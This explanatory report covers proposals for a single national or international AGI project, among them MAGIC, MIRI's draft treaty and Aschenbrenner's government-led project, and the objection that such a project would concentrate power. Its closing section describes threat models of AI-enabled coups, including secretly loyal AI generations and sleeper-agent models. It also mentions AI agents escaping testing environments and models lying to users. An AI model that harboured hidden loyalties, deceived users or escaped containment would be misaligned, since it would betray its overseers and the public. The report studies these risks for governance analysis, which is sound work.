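# Proposals for a single national or international AGI project, and the objection that it would concentrate power

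## 2023: the proposal for one international AGI laboratory

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do. Several companies are trying to build it, and some also aim to build superintelligence, which is AI much more capable than the most capable humans. Since 2023, some researchers and campaigners have proposed moving the most advanced part of this work from competing companies to one organisation run by one or more governments. Such an organisation is a single project, and it is an exclusive project if the law also bans comparable development by anyone else.

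Much of the case for a single project is that it could avoid a race. A company that fears its rivals has a reason to skimp on safety, while a project without rivals could slow down or stop when a system looked dangerous. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* says a monopoly could leave more time than regulated private companies would to deal with misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. Government involvement could also improve security. Anyone who copies a trained model's weights, the very large set of numbers that make it up, has the model, so one heavily guarded site may be safer than several company offices.

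Advocates cite two historical models, the Manhattan Project and CERN. The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, and people who cite it usually have secrecy and state control in mind. CERN is the physics laboratory near Geneva that a group of European countries founded in the 1950s and still run together, and people cite it as an example of shared ownership.

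Critics object that a single project would concentrate power, because whoever controlled the only AGI might be too powerful for any court, parliament or rival state to hold to account.

### The Multinational AGI Consortium

In October 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* that one institution do all of the world's advanced AI development, and that a treaty forbid it everywhere else. Miotti presented the idea to a general audience the same year in a TIME article, *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe*, where he called the institution the "Multilateral AGI Consortium".

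Some proposals for regulating AI relied on auditors who would examine a system after its developer had built it. Hausenloy and colleagues think that is too late, because a system might improve rapidly during training, so somebody has to monitor the training itself and be able to abort it. They conclude that development must happen in one central facility and be banned everywhere else. But monitoring doesn't require a single facility, because inspectors with the power to stop a training run could also work in the data centres of several companies. People who later proposed an inspectorate without a laboratory took this approach.

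MAGIC has four defining features: it is exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collective. Exclusivity, the most important of these, means that nobody outside MAGIC could lawfully train a model with more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. *Taking control*, a companion paper (Miotti, 2023), describes this as around the size of ChatGPT. The proposal bases the ban on computing power because AGI has no agreed definition. Computing power is also easier to limit than algorithms and data, which are easy to copy and hide. A large training run needs thousands of specialised chips in a building that draws a lot of electricity.

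Enforcement would begin with cloud-computing companies, which rent out the chips that almost all AI developers use. Governments that signed the treaty would order these companies to block any training run above the limit. According to the paper, this should need no new domestic monitoring, since cloud providers already track the size of training runs for ordinary business reasons. Over time, the signatories would also keep a directory of advanced AI chips and restrict exports of the chips, their designs and the manufacturing equipment to countries that stayed out of the treaty or broke it. This looked manageable in 2023. The paper cites an estimate by the researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than 100 actors, and perhaps only 30, could gather enough chips to train a leading model.

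The paper acknowledges that the proposal depends on computing power remaining a good proxy for a model's capability. As developers find better algorithms, they can reach the same capability with less computation, so a fixed limit stops fewer of the models it was meant to stop. The paper therefore proposes lowering the limit over time.

Because of its focus on safety, MAGIC would not try to build the most powerful models as fast as possible. Researchers would begin with models at about the level of GPT-4, then the leading model, and look for designs whose behaviour they could understand and bound. They would first try to match existing capabilities with a provably safe system. If that worked, they would expand its abilities slowly; otherwise they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The paper acknowledges that safer designs may perform worse and that there is little empirical evidence for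 such designs so far. The research could also backfire if it produced a method for getting the same ability out of a smaller opaque model and that method leaked, because someone else could then use it to get far more out of a large one. MAGIC's staff would therefore vet findings before sharing them, even with researchers from the member countries.

The proposal models the laboratory's security on that of a nuclear weapons facility. The computers would have no connection to the internet. Scientists would work in separate compartments, undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", and sign secrecy agreements, with prison as a possible penalty for breaking them. Non-compete clauses would keep them from similar work after they left. The authors cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that such secrecy is possible. They acknowledge that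 centralisation may slow safety research, which would probably go faster with many groups trying different approaches. As a compromise, they suggest a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each choosing its own scientific direction, although that would make security and control harder.

The treaty would make the project collective. Powerful states such as the United States and China could champion it with an initial coalition, but they would have to promise early on that every other country could join. Members would share the benefits, at first scientific results such as new medicines and later, if general-purpose systems proved safe, the economic gains from automation. The paper describes a conflict between inclusion and security, and proposes to resolve it through wide participation in the ban and narrow participation in the most advanced research. Most member states would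 therefore give up the right to build advanced AI without gaining access to the laboratory building it.

CERN differs on that last point, because no law stops a country from building its own particle accelerator. CERN leads because of the cost of its machines. Physicists who dislike how it is run can work elsewhere, whereas AGI researchers under MAGIC would have no other lawful place to do their work.

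### What would restrain the people in charge

Some features of the proposal by Hausenloy and colleagues could act as checks. Member states would verify one another's compliance with the ban, so no government could easily use the treaty as cover for a private programme. Shared benefits would give many countries a stake in how the project was run. The site would be in a neutral country such as Singapore, which has good relations with both Washington and Beijing, so neither government could simply send in its own police. If MAGIC became a network of laboratories, scientists in one might notice and resist abuses in another, though Hausenloy and colleagues raise the network only as a way to help research.

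Most of these measures restrain states from cheating on each other but do little to restrain the director of MAGIC or a faction among its staff. The security rules may even help such people, because scientists who see only part of the work and risk prison for talking about it would struggle to raise an alarm. Early on, a member state that disliked the project's direction could threaten to leave and withdraw its money, chips and cooperation. That threat would weaken once MAGIC had a system that could do most intellectual work, because the members would then need MAGIC far more than it needed them.

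The proposal does not specify a voting rule, a governing board, a court, a procedure for removing the leaders, or who would decide that a system was safe enough to release. It explicitly sets political feasibility aside and only sketches a route in which the United States and a few other countries adopt national bans, these grow into a treaty, and the treaty creates MAGIC. The omissions are understandable in a proposal of a few pages, but they leave out what a critic worried about power would want to know.

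Miotti's two companion papers add some detail about the institution, mostly by giving it more responsibilities. In *Taking control*, MAGIC sets and updates the compute limit, certifies the national regulators who supervise mid-sized training runs, and maintains a "kill switch", an emergency system for halting training or withdrawing a model already in use. Miotti describes the result as "democratic oversight", but the paper gives the decisions to world leaders, regulators and experts, and does not explain how citizens or legislatures would overrule them.

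*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) drafts the legal text. It bans civilian and military training above 10^24 FLOP and requires regulation of any training above 10^21. Its safeguards include a conference of all the parties at least once a year in Geneva, an international hotline, and protection for whistleblowers. But states that disagree about the treaty can rely only on negotiation and other peaceful means of their choice, and no court is required to hear the case. The parties also promise only to negotiate in good faith to create the agency that would verify compliance.

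The same agency would inspect others, do its own research on powerful AI, and adjust the limits. The ban may end when the agency "acquires compelling evidence" that it can safely build human-level AI and superintelligence. The agency would therefore judge its own readiness, even though it would have the most to gain from going ahead.

Other designs separate these jobs. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, lists as possible institutions a joint laboratory for very high-risk AI, a council for political decisions, a commission for scientific advice, an agency to set standards and monitor compliance, and a mechanism to settle disputes. The people who run the laboratory would then not also write its rules, though the other institutions might still fail to restrain a laboratory with superintelligence.

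### A limit that has to keep falling

The compute limit creates its own problem for anyone worried about concentrated power. An illustrative calculation, not taken from any of these proposals, shows its rough size. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that training efficiency improves roughly sixfold a year. At that rate, the same capability would need 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 times less computation after three years, so what took 10^24 FLOP in 2023 would take about 4.6 × 10^21 in 2026.

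Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips together cost around $500,000 in 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that they would take about a week to complete a run of 10^22 FLOP. At that speed, 10^24 FLOP would take nearly two years, and 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP a little over three days. By 2026, a well-funded university department could therefore produce a capability that only a large data centre could have produced in reasonable time in 2023.

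The exact rate is uncertain. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold a year, which gives 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP after three years instead. Nobody knows what level of capability is dangerous, either. If that level is well above what 10^24 FLOP could produce in 2023, the authorities have some time, but at sixfold a year a thousandfold safety margin lasts less than four years.

Whichever figure is right, the enforcers have to monitor smaller amounts of computing as the limit falls. At first they deal with a few cloud companies. Later they need to know what universities and small firms are doing with their machines, and if progress continued for long enough, they would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this at all, and think it would be wrong to try. A body that began with authority over a few dozen companies would end with authority over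 most of the world's computing, and under MAGIC it would also be the only body exempt from the limit.

One way to slow this down is to restrict research that makes training more efficient, which means policing ideas as well as machines.

### From a laboratory to a ban

The idea of a joint laboratory appeared again in 2024, when ControlAI, the non-profit that Miotti founded and leads, published *A Narrow Path*. This three-phase plan includes an international laboratory called GUARD. In the first phase, countries adopt laws meant to stop anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, they build international institutions to keep that arrangement stable among rival powers. In the third, researchers work out the science of AI that stays under human control. One reader who commented on the announcement saw the plan as a variant of a Manhattan Project for AI, with more emphasis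 on international stability and a ban on competitors.

In 2023, MAGIC and the ban were one proposal, and the laboratory was the attractive half, where scientists from everywhere would work together on a cure for cancer. In *A Narrow Path*, the ban comes first and does not depend on a laboratory existing. Another commenter found the old weakness in it, that monitoring large data centres does little to block improvements in algorithms.

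By 2026 Miotti was arguing publicly for the ban. In February, on the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence (with Andrea Miotti)* (2026), Miotti advocated a global prohibition on AI systems that can outsmart and overpower humans. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), published in the magazine Persuasion in June, Miotti asks the United States to ban superintelligence at home and negotiate a "trust but verify" agreement abroad. Signatories would deter outsiders with export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation. In September, TIME, which had carried the case for MAGIC three years earlier, published Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026).

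Miotti no longer asks governments to build a joint laboratory, but whether it remains a long-term aim is unclear. The June essay neither proposes one nor retracts the earlier proposal. Miotti does write there that no technical solution is in sight that would keep humans in control of AI vastly smarter than they are. This is hard to square with MAGIC, because a laboratory meant to find that solution then seems too distant a hope to put at the centre of a treaty. The essay is still consistent with the sequence in *A Narrow Path*, a ban now and joint research later.

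In the same essay, Miotti argues for acting quickly because he thinks the resources needed for superintelligence could shrink so far within a few years that monitoring becomes impossible. The falling limit is based on the same concern.

### An inspectorate without a laboratory

The most detailed plan of this kind comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has warned about superintelligence for two decades. Its draft agreement of November 2025, by Scher and colleagues, keeps MAGIC's limit of 10^24 FLOP and drops the laboratory. Nobody would be automatically exempt, but the treaty's technical body could authorise larger runs for specific purposes it judged safe, such as medical technology. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Any chip cluster more powerful than 16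 H100s would have to move into a monitored facility.

The draft also restricts research to keep the limit from falling so fast. Parties would prohibit or control work that advances general AI towards superintelligence or makes training much more efficient, while narrow uses such as medical diagnosis would remain unrestricted. The authors say they dislike this but see no alternative, because capabilities grow with better algorithms as well as more computation.

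MIRI's proposal includes many of the governing bodies that MAGIC lacked. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, governs by consensus. It appoints the Director-General of the technical body for a four-year term, renewable once, and can recall the Director-General. Either government can veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency the Director-General may tighten the rules alone, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. The remaining procedures in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) are a five-day deadline for answering accusations, short-notice inspections, protected channels for whistleblowers, a review conference every three years, and twelve months' notice for any country that wants to leave.

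An inspectorate of this kind has a large advantage over MAGIC because it avoids the worst part of the power-concentration objection. Its officials would have no AGI of their own, so a corrupt Director-General could obstruct other people's work but could not turn a superintelligence against the governments that appointed them.

The rest of the objection still applies to the proposal. The technical body could pause a training run, veto the transfer of AI chips and decide which research methods were lawful. Verification would extend into researchers' working lives through interviews. A related draft treaty, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further. Its Article IX would allow inspectors to be stationed permanently in selected organisations, including some that had only done AI research in the past. The US and Chinese governments would also control the checks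 on abuse. If they agreed on an abuse, no other signatory could veto it. A country outside the agreement that tried to build superintelligence could face sanctions or, as a last resort, a military strike. On a plain reading, the consensus rule would also let either government block the other's attempt to recall a Director-General.

In response to the charge of authoritarianism, Scher and colleagues grant that a government could misuse centralised chips, monitored training and lists of researchers. But they think the alternative is far worse. Without an agreement, they expect a private company to build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. They add that governments could limit the damage by defining the new powers narrowly and sharing control of them among several states. Their argument is persuasive if one accepts their forecast.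 Someone who thinks superintelligence is distant, or that several companies would reach it together and limit each other's power, has less reason to accept inspections.

MIRI intends the ban to last until the danger has passed, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting it, including a mature science of alignment, strong controls on misuse, and the creation of a "globally-monitored AI development project" that proceeds with caution, though they do not say who would run the project.

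## 2024: Aschenbrenner's case for a project led by the United States government

Hausenloy and colleagues wanted governments to take over advanced AI together so that the work could go slowly. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, predicted that the US government would instead take charge of AI development to reach superintelligence before China. He made this prediction in *IV. The Project*, part of his 165-page essay *Situational Awareness*.

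Aschenbrenner calls this claim descriptive rather than normative. He thinks some form of government AGI project will exist by 2027 or 2028, and he compares the path to it with the Covid pandemic. In early March 2020 the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. With AI, he expects a few years of startling progress, then a frightening demonstration, such as a system that helps novices make bioweapons, and then a late and clumsy government response. The Manhattan Project also started slowly. Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, but officials at first gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000, and the full-scale effort began in December 1941. Aschenbrenner expects an intelligence explosion (a rapid rise in AI ability that begins when AI takes over AI research)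 to be under way by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence to follow by 2030.

He also recommends a government project, which he thinks is the only sane option. This recommendation could be wrong even if his forecast is right. He wants the government to start a couple of years before the intelligence explosion, rather than in the middle of it, so that officials have time to secure the laboratories and get a merged organisation working. Much of his case depends on the project being inevitable, because the debate is then about how to run it rather than whether to have one, but critics soon replied that centralisation is a choice.

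Aschenbrenner suggests that the government might work with AI companies much as the Defense Department works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He thinks the project probably wouldn't be a literal nationalisation, with researchers on the military payroll, though he doesn't rule that out. The leading AI companies and cloud providers would form a joint venture with the government, through defence contracts or something similar, and agree more or less voluntarily to merge their efforts. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. After the dangerous period, companies could sell civilian applications, as Boeing used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner.

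### The case for government control

Aschenbrenner begins with national defence. He expects superintelligence to make the entire US arsenal obsolete, probably by the early 2030s, and thinks a lead of a few months could decide a war. The United States would urgently need defences against superhuman hacking, new biological weapons, and swarms of drones able to destroy its nuclear deterrent in a surprise attack. He therefore puts AGI in the same category as nuclear weapons rather than the internet.

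His second argument is that such a weapon needs a "sane chain of command". If private companies build superintelligence, he thinks a chief executive could plausibly overthrow the US government. The executive wouldn't need employees to cooperate, because AI would by then be doing most of their work. An employee could also go rogue unnoticed, because the companies have so few internal controls. Aschenbrenner asks readers to imagine Elon Musk with final command of the nuclear arsenal, or a non-profit board able to seize it. Democracies decided long ago that elected governments should control the military, so he considers leaving superintelligence with companies the radical proposal.

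He describes the rest of the argument as Burkean, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century writer who trusted long-established institutions over newly designed ones. The US military could already seize power or kill almost every civilian in the country. Aschenbrenner credits constitutional institutions that have held for hundreds of years with preventing this, rather than private companies with nuclear arsenals of their own. He says the special governance structures of AI companies, by contrast, "collapsed the first time they were tested". He seems to mean November 2023, when OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days.

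This is a strong argument against leaving superintelligence to an unsupervised executive. It is a weaker argument that the companies must merge, because a government could also supervise several of them from outside. Aschenbrenner gives his reasons for rejecting that option in his arguments about security and safety.

Aschenbrenner thinks no private company could protect model weights against the full effort of Chinese intelligence. Researchers would need extreme vetting, constant monitoring and limits on their freedom to leave, and the data centres would need physical protection that only a government can provide. Harris and Harris (2025) give this worry some support in *America's Superintelligence Project*, a study for the firm Gladstone AI. They interviewed more than 100 specialists over twelve months and concluded that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every leading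 American laboratory. One researcher told them of a running joke that his employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab". Much of this testimony is anonymous and hard to weigh. The study also identifies a problem for a national project. American data centres rely on components from China, so a government that built quickly with existing parts could install hardware that Chinese intelligence had compromised.

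Aschenbrenner's safety argument is about decisions under time pressure. He imagines officials who see ambiguous signs that the next system might escape control. They could delay its training by three months to find out more, but intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He thinks regulation would be too slow for such decisions and competing companies would push on regardless, whereas a merged project could "spend some of our lead" on safety. He admits that the government might not be competent either. Much of the pressure in his example would also remain, because a merger would end the race between American companies but not the race with China, which he wants the project to win.

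Finally, he argues that only a government could stabilise the international situation. It would bring together the democracies' scientists and chips, protect data centres from attack, and lead an agreement to stop the spread of superintelligence, by force if necessary.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang object to this last step in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). A rival state would have reason to fear an American project whether it succeeded, leaving the United States dominant, or failed, releasing an AI that nobody controlled. They therefore expect rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance, first with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs and then, if those fail, with physical attacks on data centres. A desert site would offer little protection, because a computing cluster of that size is hard to hide. Aschenbrenner anticipates sabotage and treats it as a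 reason for stronger defences. But defences don't remove the motive, and Harris and Harris want an American project that would itself disrupt similar projects abroad. A company close to superintelligence might also be attacked, though an openly declared national race would make the threat to rivals much clearer.

### The checks on the government

Aschenbrenner wants the government in charge partly because other people can restrain it. He first lists restraints that already exist: constitutions, laws, courts, a shared commitment to liberal democracy, and generals who refuse illegal orders. There is good evidence that some of these work. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so, and he gave them back. But the ruling worked because Truman obeyed it, and a president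 who wanted to defy a court would have needed many people's help. Officers would have less power to refuse if AI systems could do their work, a problem critics discussed later in 2024.

Congress would control the project's funding. Aschenbrenner thinks lawmakers would have to be involved because the project would cost trillions of dollars, and to provide checks and balances. He notes that neither Congress nor the vice president knew about the Manhattan Project, and says the country probably shouldn't repeat that. He suggests that the Senate confirm the AGI project's key officials. Congress would have the most power at the beginning. Once the cluster was running, the government would already have spent much of the money, and anyone who voted to withhold the rest would be accused of letting China win. Lawmakers would also depend on classified briefings from the officials they were supposed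 to supervise.

Private contractors might be another restraint, since some of the staff and equipment would stay outside the government. Companies make components for nuclear weapons but are never allowed to possess a finished one, so Aschenbrenner calls the degree of privatisation in his version unprecedented for a weapon of mass destruction. A contractor that objected to an order could refuse to carry it out, but one that had merged its research into the project might have little left to withdraw.

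Abroad, he proposes a coalition of democracies that would include Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO countries, and he expects it to provide "helpful checks and balances". His model is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, a secret pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to pool their work on the atomic bomb, never to use it against each other, and to use it against others only by mutual consent.

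The pact's later history is discouraging. Britain consented to the bombing of Japan in July 1945. The next year Congress passed a law that ended nearly all nuclear cooperation with other countries. Most of its members had never heard of the pact, whose secrecy was one reason it was so fragile. In 1948 Britain, the junior partner, gave up its right of consent, less than five years after gaining it.

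A wider group of countries, including some that aren't democracies, would get a different offer, modelled on Atoms for Peace and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to use it offensively against them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on how they used AI. Like most members of MAGIC, they would have a stake in the project but little means of enforcing the promise made to them.

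Aschenbrenner's case depends on these checks, but he doesn't explain how any of them would operate. He asks how the project would be organised, how the checks and balances would work and what a sane chain of command would look like, and then writes that "scarcely any attention has gone into figuring this out." He regards this as perhaps the most important question of all. Others have since begun to work on it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), for example, proposes four priorities and seven safety features for a future in which the US government brings AGI development under its direct control.

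### Where the nuclear chain of command ends

The obvious model is the one for nuclear weapons, which Gibbons (2026) examines closely in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an article in War on the Rocks. In the United States, the president has sole authority to order a launch, and no other official has to agree. An aide carries the equipment, and the president carries a card to prove his or her identity. These procedures are good at stopping an impostor or a rogue officer, but they aren't designed to stop the president.

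Harris and Harris warn that superintelligence would concentrate power in ways that traditional checks and balances weren't designed for. They call for democratic accountability, an economic "offramp" that eventually puts the technology in the hands of ordinary Americans, and mechanisms "analogous to the nuclear chain of command" so that no person or group can wield superintelligence unchecked. They overlook that the American nuclear chain of command gives one person that kind of unchecked power.

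Gibbons notes that some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to take part in a decision to use nuclear weapons, and members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use them first. Polls show that most Americans are uncomfortable with the president having sole authority. A superintelligence project could require joint consent from the start, but joint consent is slow, and Aschenbrenner wants a government project largely because he expects fast decisions to be necessary.

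Gibbons doesn't conclude that companies should keep control. She compares the president with the heads of AI companies, who also act alone when they decide whether to release models that could eventually contribute to harming millions of people. A national project would therefore replace one kind of single decision-maker with another. This has advantages, since voters choose presidents, Congress can impeach them, and the Constitution limits their time in office.

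The fact that no president has used the nuclear arsenal to take power at home is also weak evidence about superintelligence, because superintelligence would be much better suited to the purpose. It might gradually and secretly watch political opponents, write propaganda and run a government department without its staff, none of which a president can do with a nuclear missile.

### What the government has done since

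The idea of a national project soon reached the US government. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission suggested multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, much like the arrangement Aschenbrenner had described. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

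Institutions to match this language have not followed. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked the predictions in *Situational Awareness* against events up to May 2026. Most of the forecasts he examined about technology and infrastructure were correct or on course, but most of the political ones were not. The companies had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and no coalition of democracies had formed. The government had even loosened export controls.

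The government moved closer to the companies in 2026. In June, President Donald Trump signed a national security memorandum that seeks deeper partnerships with AI companies and directs agencies to guard leading models and data centres against foreign adversaries, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). The memorandum addresses part of Aschenbrenner's security argument but leaves development in private hands. Federal agencies have also committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, led by the Energy Department, according to Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. Its 278 projects use AI to speed up scientific research rather than to build AGI.

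The "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump announced on 4 October 2026, is less like The Project than its name suggests. Trump has ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" whenever they mean AI, so the name doesn't indicate a plan to build superintelligence in the usual sense. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Force with three other officials, and it answers to Trump and his chief of staff. Its job is to coordinate the federal government's efforts and its dealings with companies and the public. It had no budget or statutory authority when Trump announced it, as Stan reported in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

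Clayton said the Force would review existing law and consider what Congress might do, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). By mid-October it had a charter and was telling AI companies to report incidents, as Stan wrote in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Its members have powers through their own agencies. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that escaped their testing environments. But the Force's announced role would not let it merge the companies, take over their research or command their models.

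Aschenbrenner expected alarming events like those escapes to make the government get involved. So far the response has been an investigation, a coordinating body and a one-page safety accord between Trump and several companies that includes no penalties or timeline. His forecast may still come true, since it extends to 2028 and he predicted a long period of official neglect before a sudden change. But as of the end of 2026, the United States has no single project and no law to create one.

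### Nationalisation from the left and a smaller stake

Some of the recent pressure for public control comes from people whose politics are very different from Aschenbrenner's. The journalist Spencer Ackerman made the case in the online publication Zeteo in October 2026 and expanded on it days later. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman 2026) starts from nearly the same premise as Aschenbrenner, that AI is a weapon of mass destruction and private owners shouldn't control it. Ackerman wants the American left to get used to the idea of taking industries from their owners, which he sees as a matter of popular sovereignty. He argues that the companies can't set their own limits, and cites a bill that Anthropic supports as evidence. By his account, the bill would let regulators block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion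 of damage.

Ackerman would pay the owners nothing, and suggests using the Defense Production Act. That law lets a president put government orders ahead of a company's other business, but it is poorly suited to confiscation. Congress let its original power to requisition property lapse in 1953, the Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes property, and the steel case shows that courts will stop a president who seizes an industry without authority from Congress. Ackerman would therefore probably need a new law, and perhaps a constitutional amendment if the owners were to get nothing. He also has a harder problem than Aschenbrenner, because he distrusts the security agencies. He objects that AI companies are embedding themselves in the "Security State", but a nationalised industry could end up under the same agencies unless the law gave control to someone else.

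In June 2026 Trump spoke favourably of a smaller step, partial government ownership of AI companies, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. A minority stake would give the government money and perhaps some shareholder votes, but it wouldn't merge the companies or put officials in command of their systems. Even so, Kyrylenko (2026) argued in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, published in the conservative magazine The New American, that government stakes would concentrate still more power in Washington.

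## December 2024 onwards: the case that one project would hold too much power

Aschenbrenner treated an American AGI project as inevitable and relied on the country's existing institutions to restrain it. Six months later, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson challenged both ideas in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle the arrival of AGI. They call the piece a rough research note and hold its conclusions loosely.

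They mostly use "western" to mean American. Davidson explained in the comments on the note that they count development as centralised if only one project does pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. So a government that licensed several companies and had to approve every large training run would be regulating development heavily but not centralising it.

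### What a merger would change

Hadshar and Davidson describe three ways in which centralising would concentrate power. The most obvious is that the merged project would have no western competitors. It would have more chips, staff and money than any company has now, and fewer outsiders could check its work. Rival laboratories are among the few organisations with the expertise to notice that a developer has hidden a danger or secretly biased a model, and they have a commercial reason to say so. Competition also gives each developer a reason to show that its systems serve the public rather than the people who built them.

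Everyone else would also have less access to advanced AI. Competing companies have to sell better products sooner, to more people and at lower prices. One commenter objected that a monopoly would want to sell too, since it could charge far more than its costs. The authors replied that it could earn that money from weaker models and keep the best ones for itself. Another commenter thought people could wait a few more years for the benefits. But the authors worry less about the delay than about the imbalance between those who have the AI and those who don't, because even a short period of extreme inequality could have permanent effects.

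Finally, the project would become closer to the government. A president can pay much more attention to one project than to five. The project would also gain access to the state's other resources, and the project and the government would each be less able to stand up to the other.

Hadshar and Davidson expect two kinds of harm. The first is a loss of pluralism. Fewer people would have the means to shape the future, which would be unfair, and humanity would probably explore fewer ways of living. The second is a higher risk of a coup, in which a small group takes control of the United States, perhaps permanently.

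A well-designed project could reduce these harms. Many companies could adapt its models and compete to sell them. The law could require the project to disclose its capabilities, and forbid it from lobbying politicians or investing in media companies. Hadshar and Davidson think such measures would be weaker than competition because they would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". A company that stops selling its good models loses customers to its rivals, but a monopoly that stops following a disclosure rule would suffer only if somebody enforced the rule, and by then the project might be stronger than the enforcer. They say they have seen no plan that comes close to solving this problem.

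Competition can also fail to limit power, since rivals may collude or fall far behind. The paper acknowledges that power might become very concentrated even with several projects, in which case merging them would do less additional harm.

### Racing, theft and the verdict

A single project is supposed to avoid a race and keep the weights safe, but the note's findings on both points are mixed. Merging American companies would reduce racing between them, but perhaps not by much, because regulation could also slow them down and teams inside one project might still compete. Rivalry can improve safety when companies examine each other's systems or publish safety research to look responsible. One commenter had seen almost none of this in the previous year. In a later exchange, after several companies had released models that lied to their users, Davidson agreed that this was some evidence against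 relying on customers to demand safe AI. He still thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

Pooling American chips in a single project might lengthen the American lead over China, which would leave more time to slow down at the dangerous stage. But China might respond by centralising too, and bureaucracy might slow the merged project. A government that had justified the project to voters as a way to beat China would also find it hard to pause, even with a longer lead.

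A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more government help with security. But it would also give China a stronger reason to attack, and it might be bigger than the companies it replaced. In one hypothetical case, three laboratories with 100 employees each are replaced by one project with 1,000, any of whom could be a spy.

A commenter offered admittedly made-up arithmetic in favor of a single project. Suppose a foreign intelligence service has a 50% chance of stealing the weights from one project. If it has to divide its effort among three companies, its chance against each falls to 33%, but its chance of succeeding at least once rises to 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. This assumes that the three attempts are independent and that one theft does as much damage as another. Another commenter argued that several projects would be only as secure as the weakest of them. The authors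 answered that what matters is whether security is good enough, and that they expected the US government could provide very strong security to between two and five projects.

Their best guess, which they call very uncertain, is that centralising is "probably net bad, because of risks from power concentration". They are more confident that the answer is unclear, and they argue that nobody should feel sure centralising would be good. They also think that carrying out either arrangement well matters more than which one is chosen. Both need a competent government to go well, so a country that can't regulate several companies may not be able to run one project well either.

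### Coups without supporters

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI able to do these people's work would remove this check on power. They estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could have about 10^23 FLOP per second of computing power. Estimates for the human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. If AI used computing power as efficiently as the brain does, the company could run between one million and ten billion copies of a human-level worker, day and night.

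A leader could make such a workforce openly loyal to one person. The head of state is often the formal head of the military, and so has a respectable reason to ask that military robots obey presidential orders. Armies would be cautious about this, but a war or an arms race could make them move faster. A plotter would not need to automate the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. Even without robot soldiers, a president who replaced civil servants with obedient AI could watch opponents and enforce the law selectively against them.

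The loyalty could also be secret. A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve particular people against its stated rules. In a scenario Davidson and colleagues describe, the head of an AI project replaces the human researchers with AI systems that follow orders, then tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation makes its successor secretly loyal too, and this continues until secretly loyal systems are designing or running military equipment.

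This is still a forecast about more capable AI. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them, but Davidson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that such deception was basic and easy to discover. They thought it would be very difficult at that time to give a prominent model a secret loyalty without anyone noticing.

They see a third danger in exclusive access to the best AI. A small group might have superhuman help with hacking, weapons design and political strategy while everyone else had much weaker systems or didn't know that the stronger ones existed.

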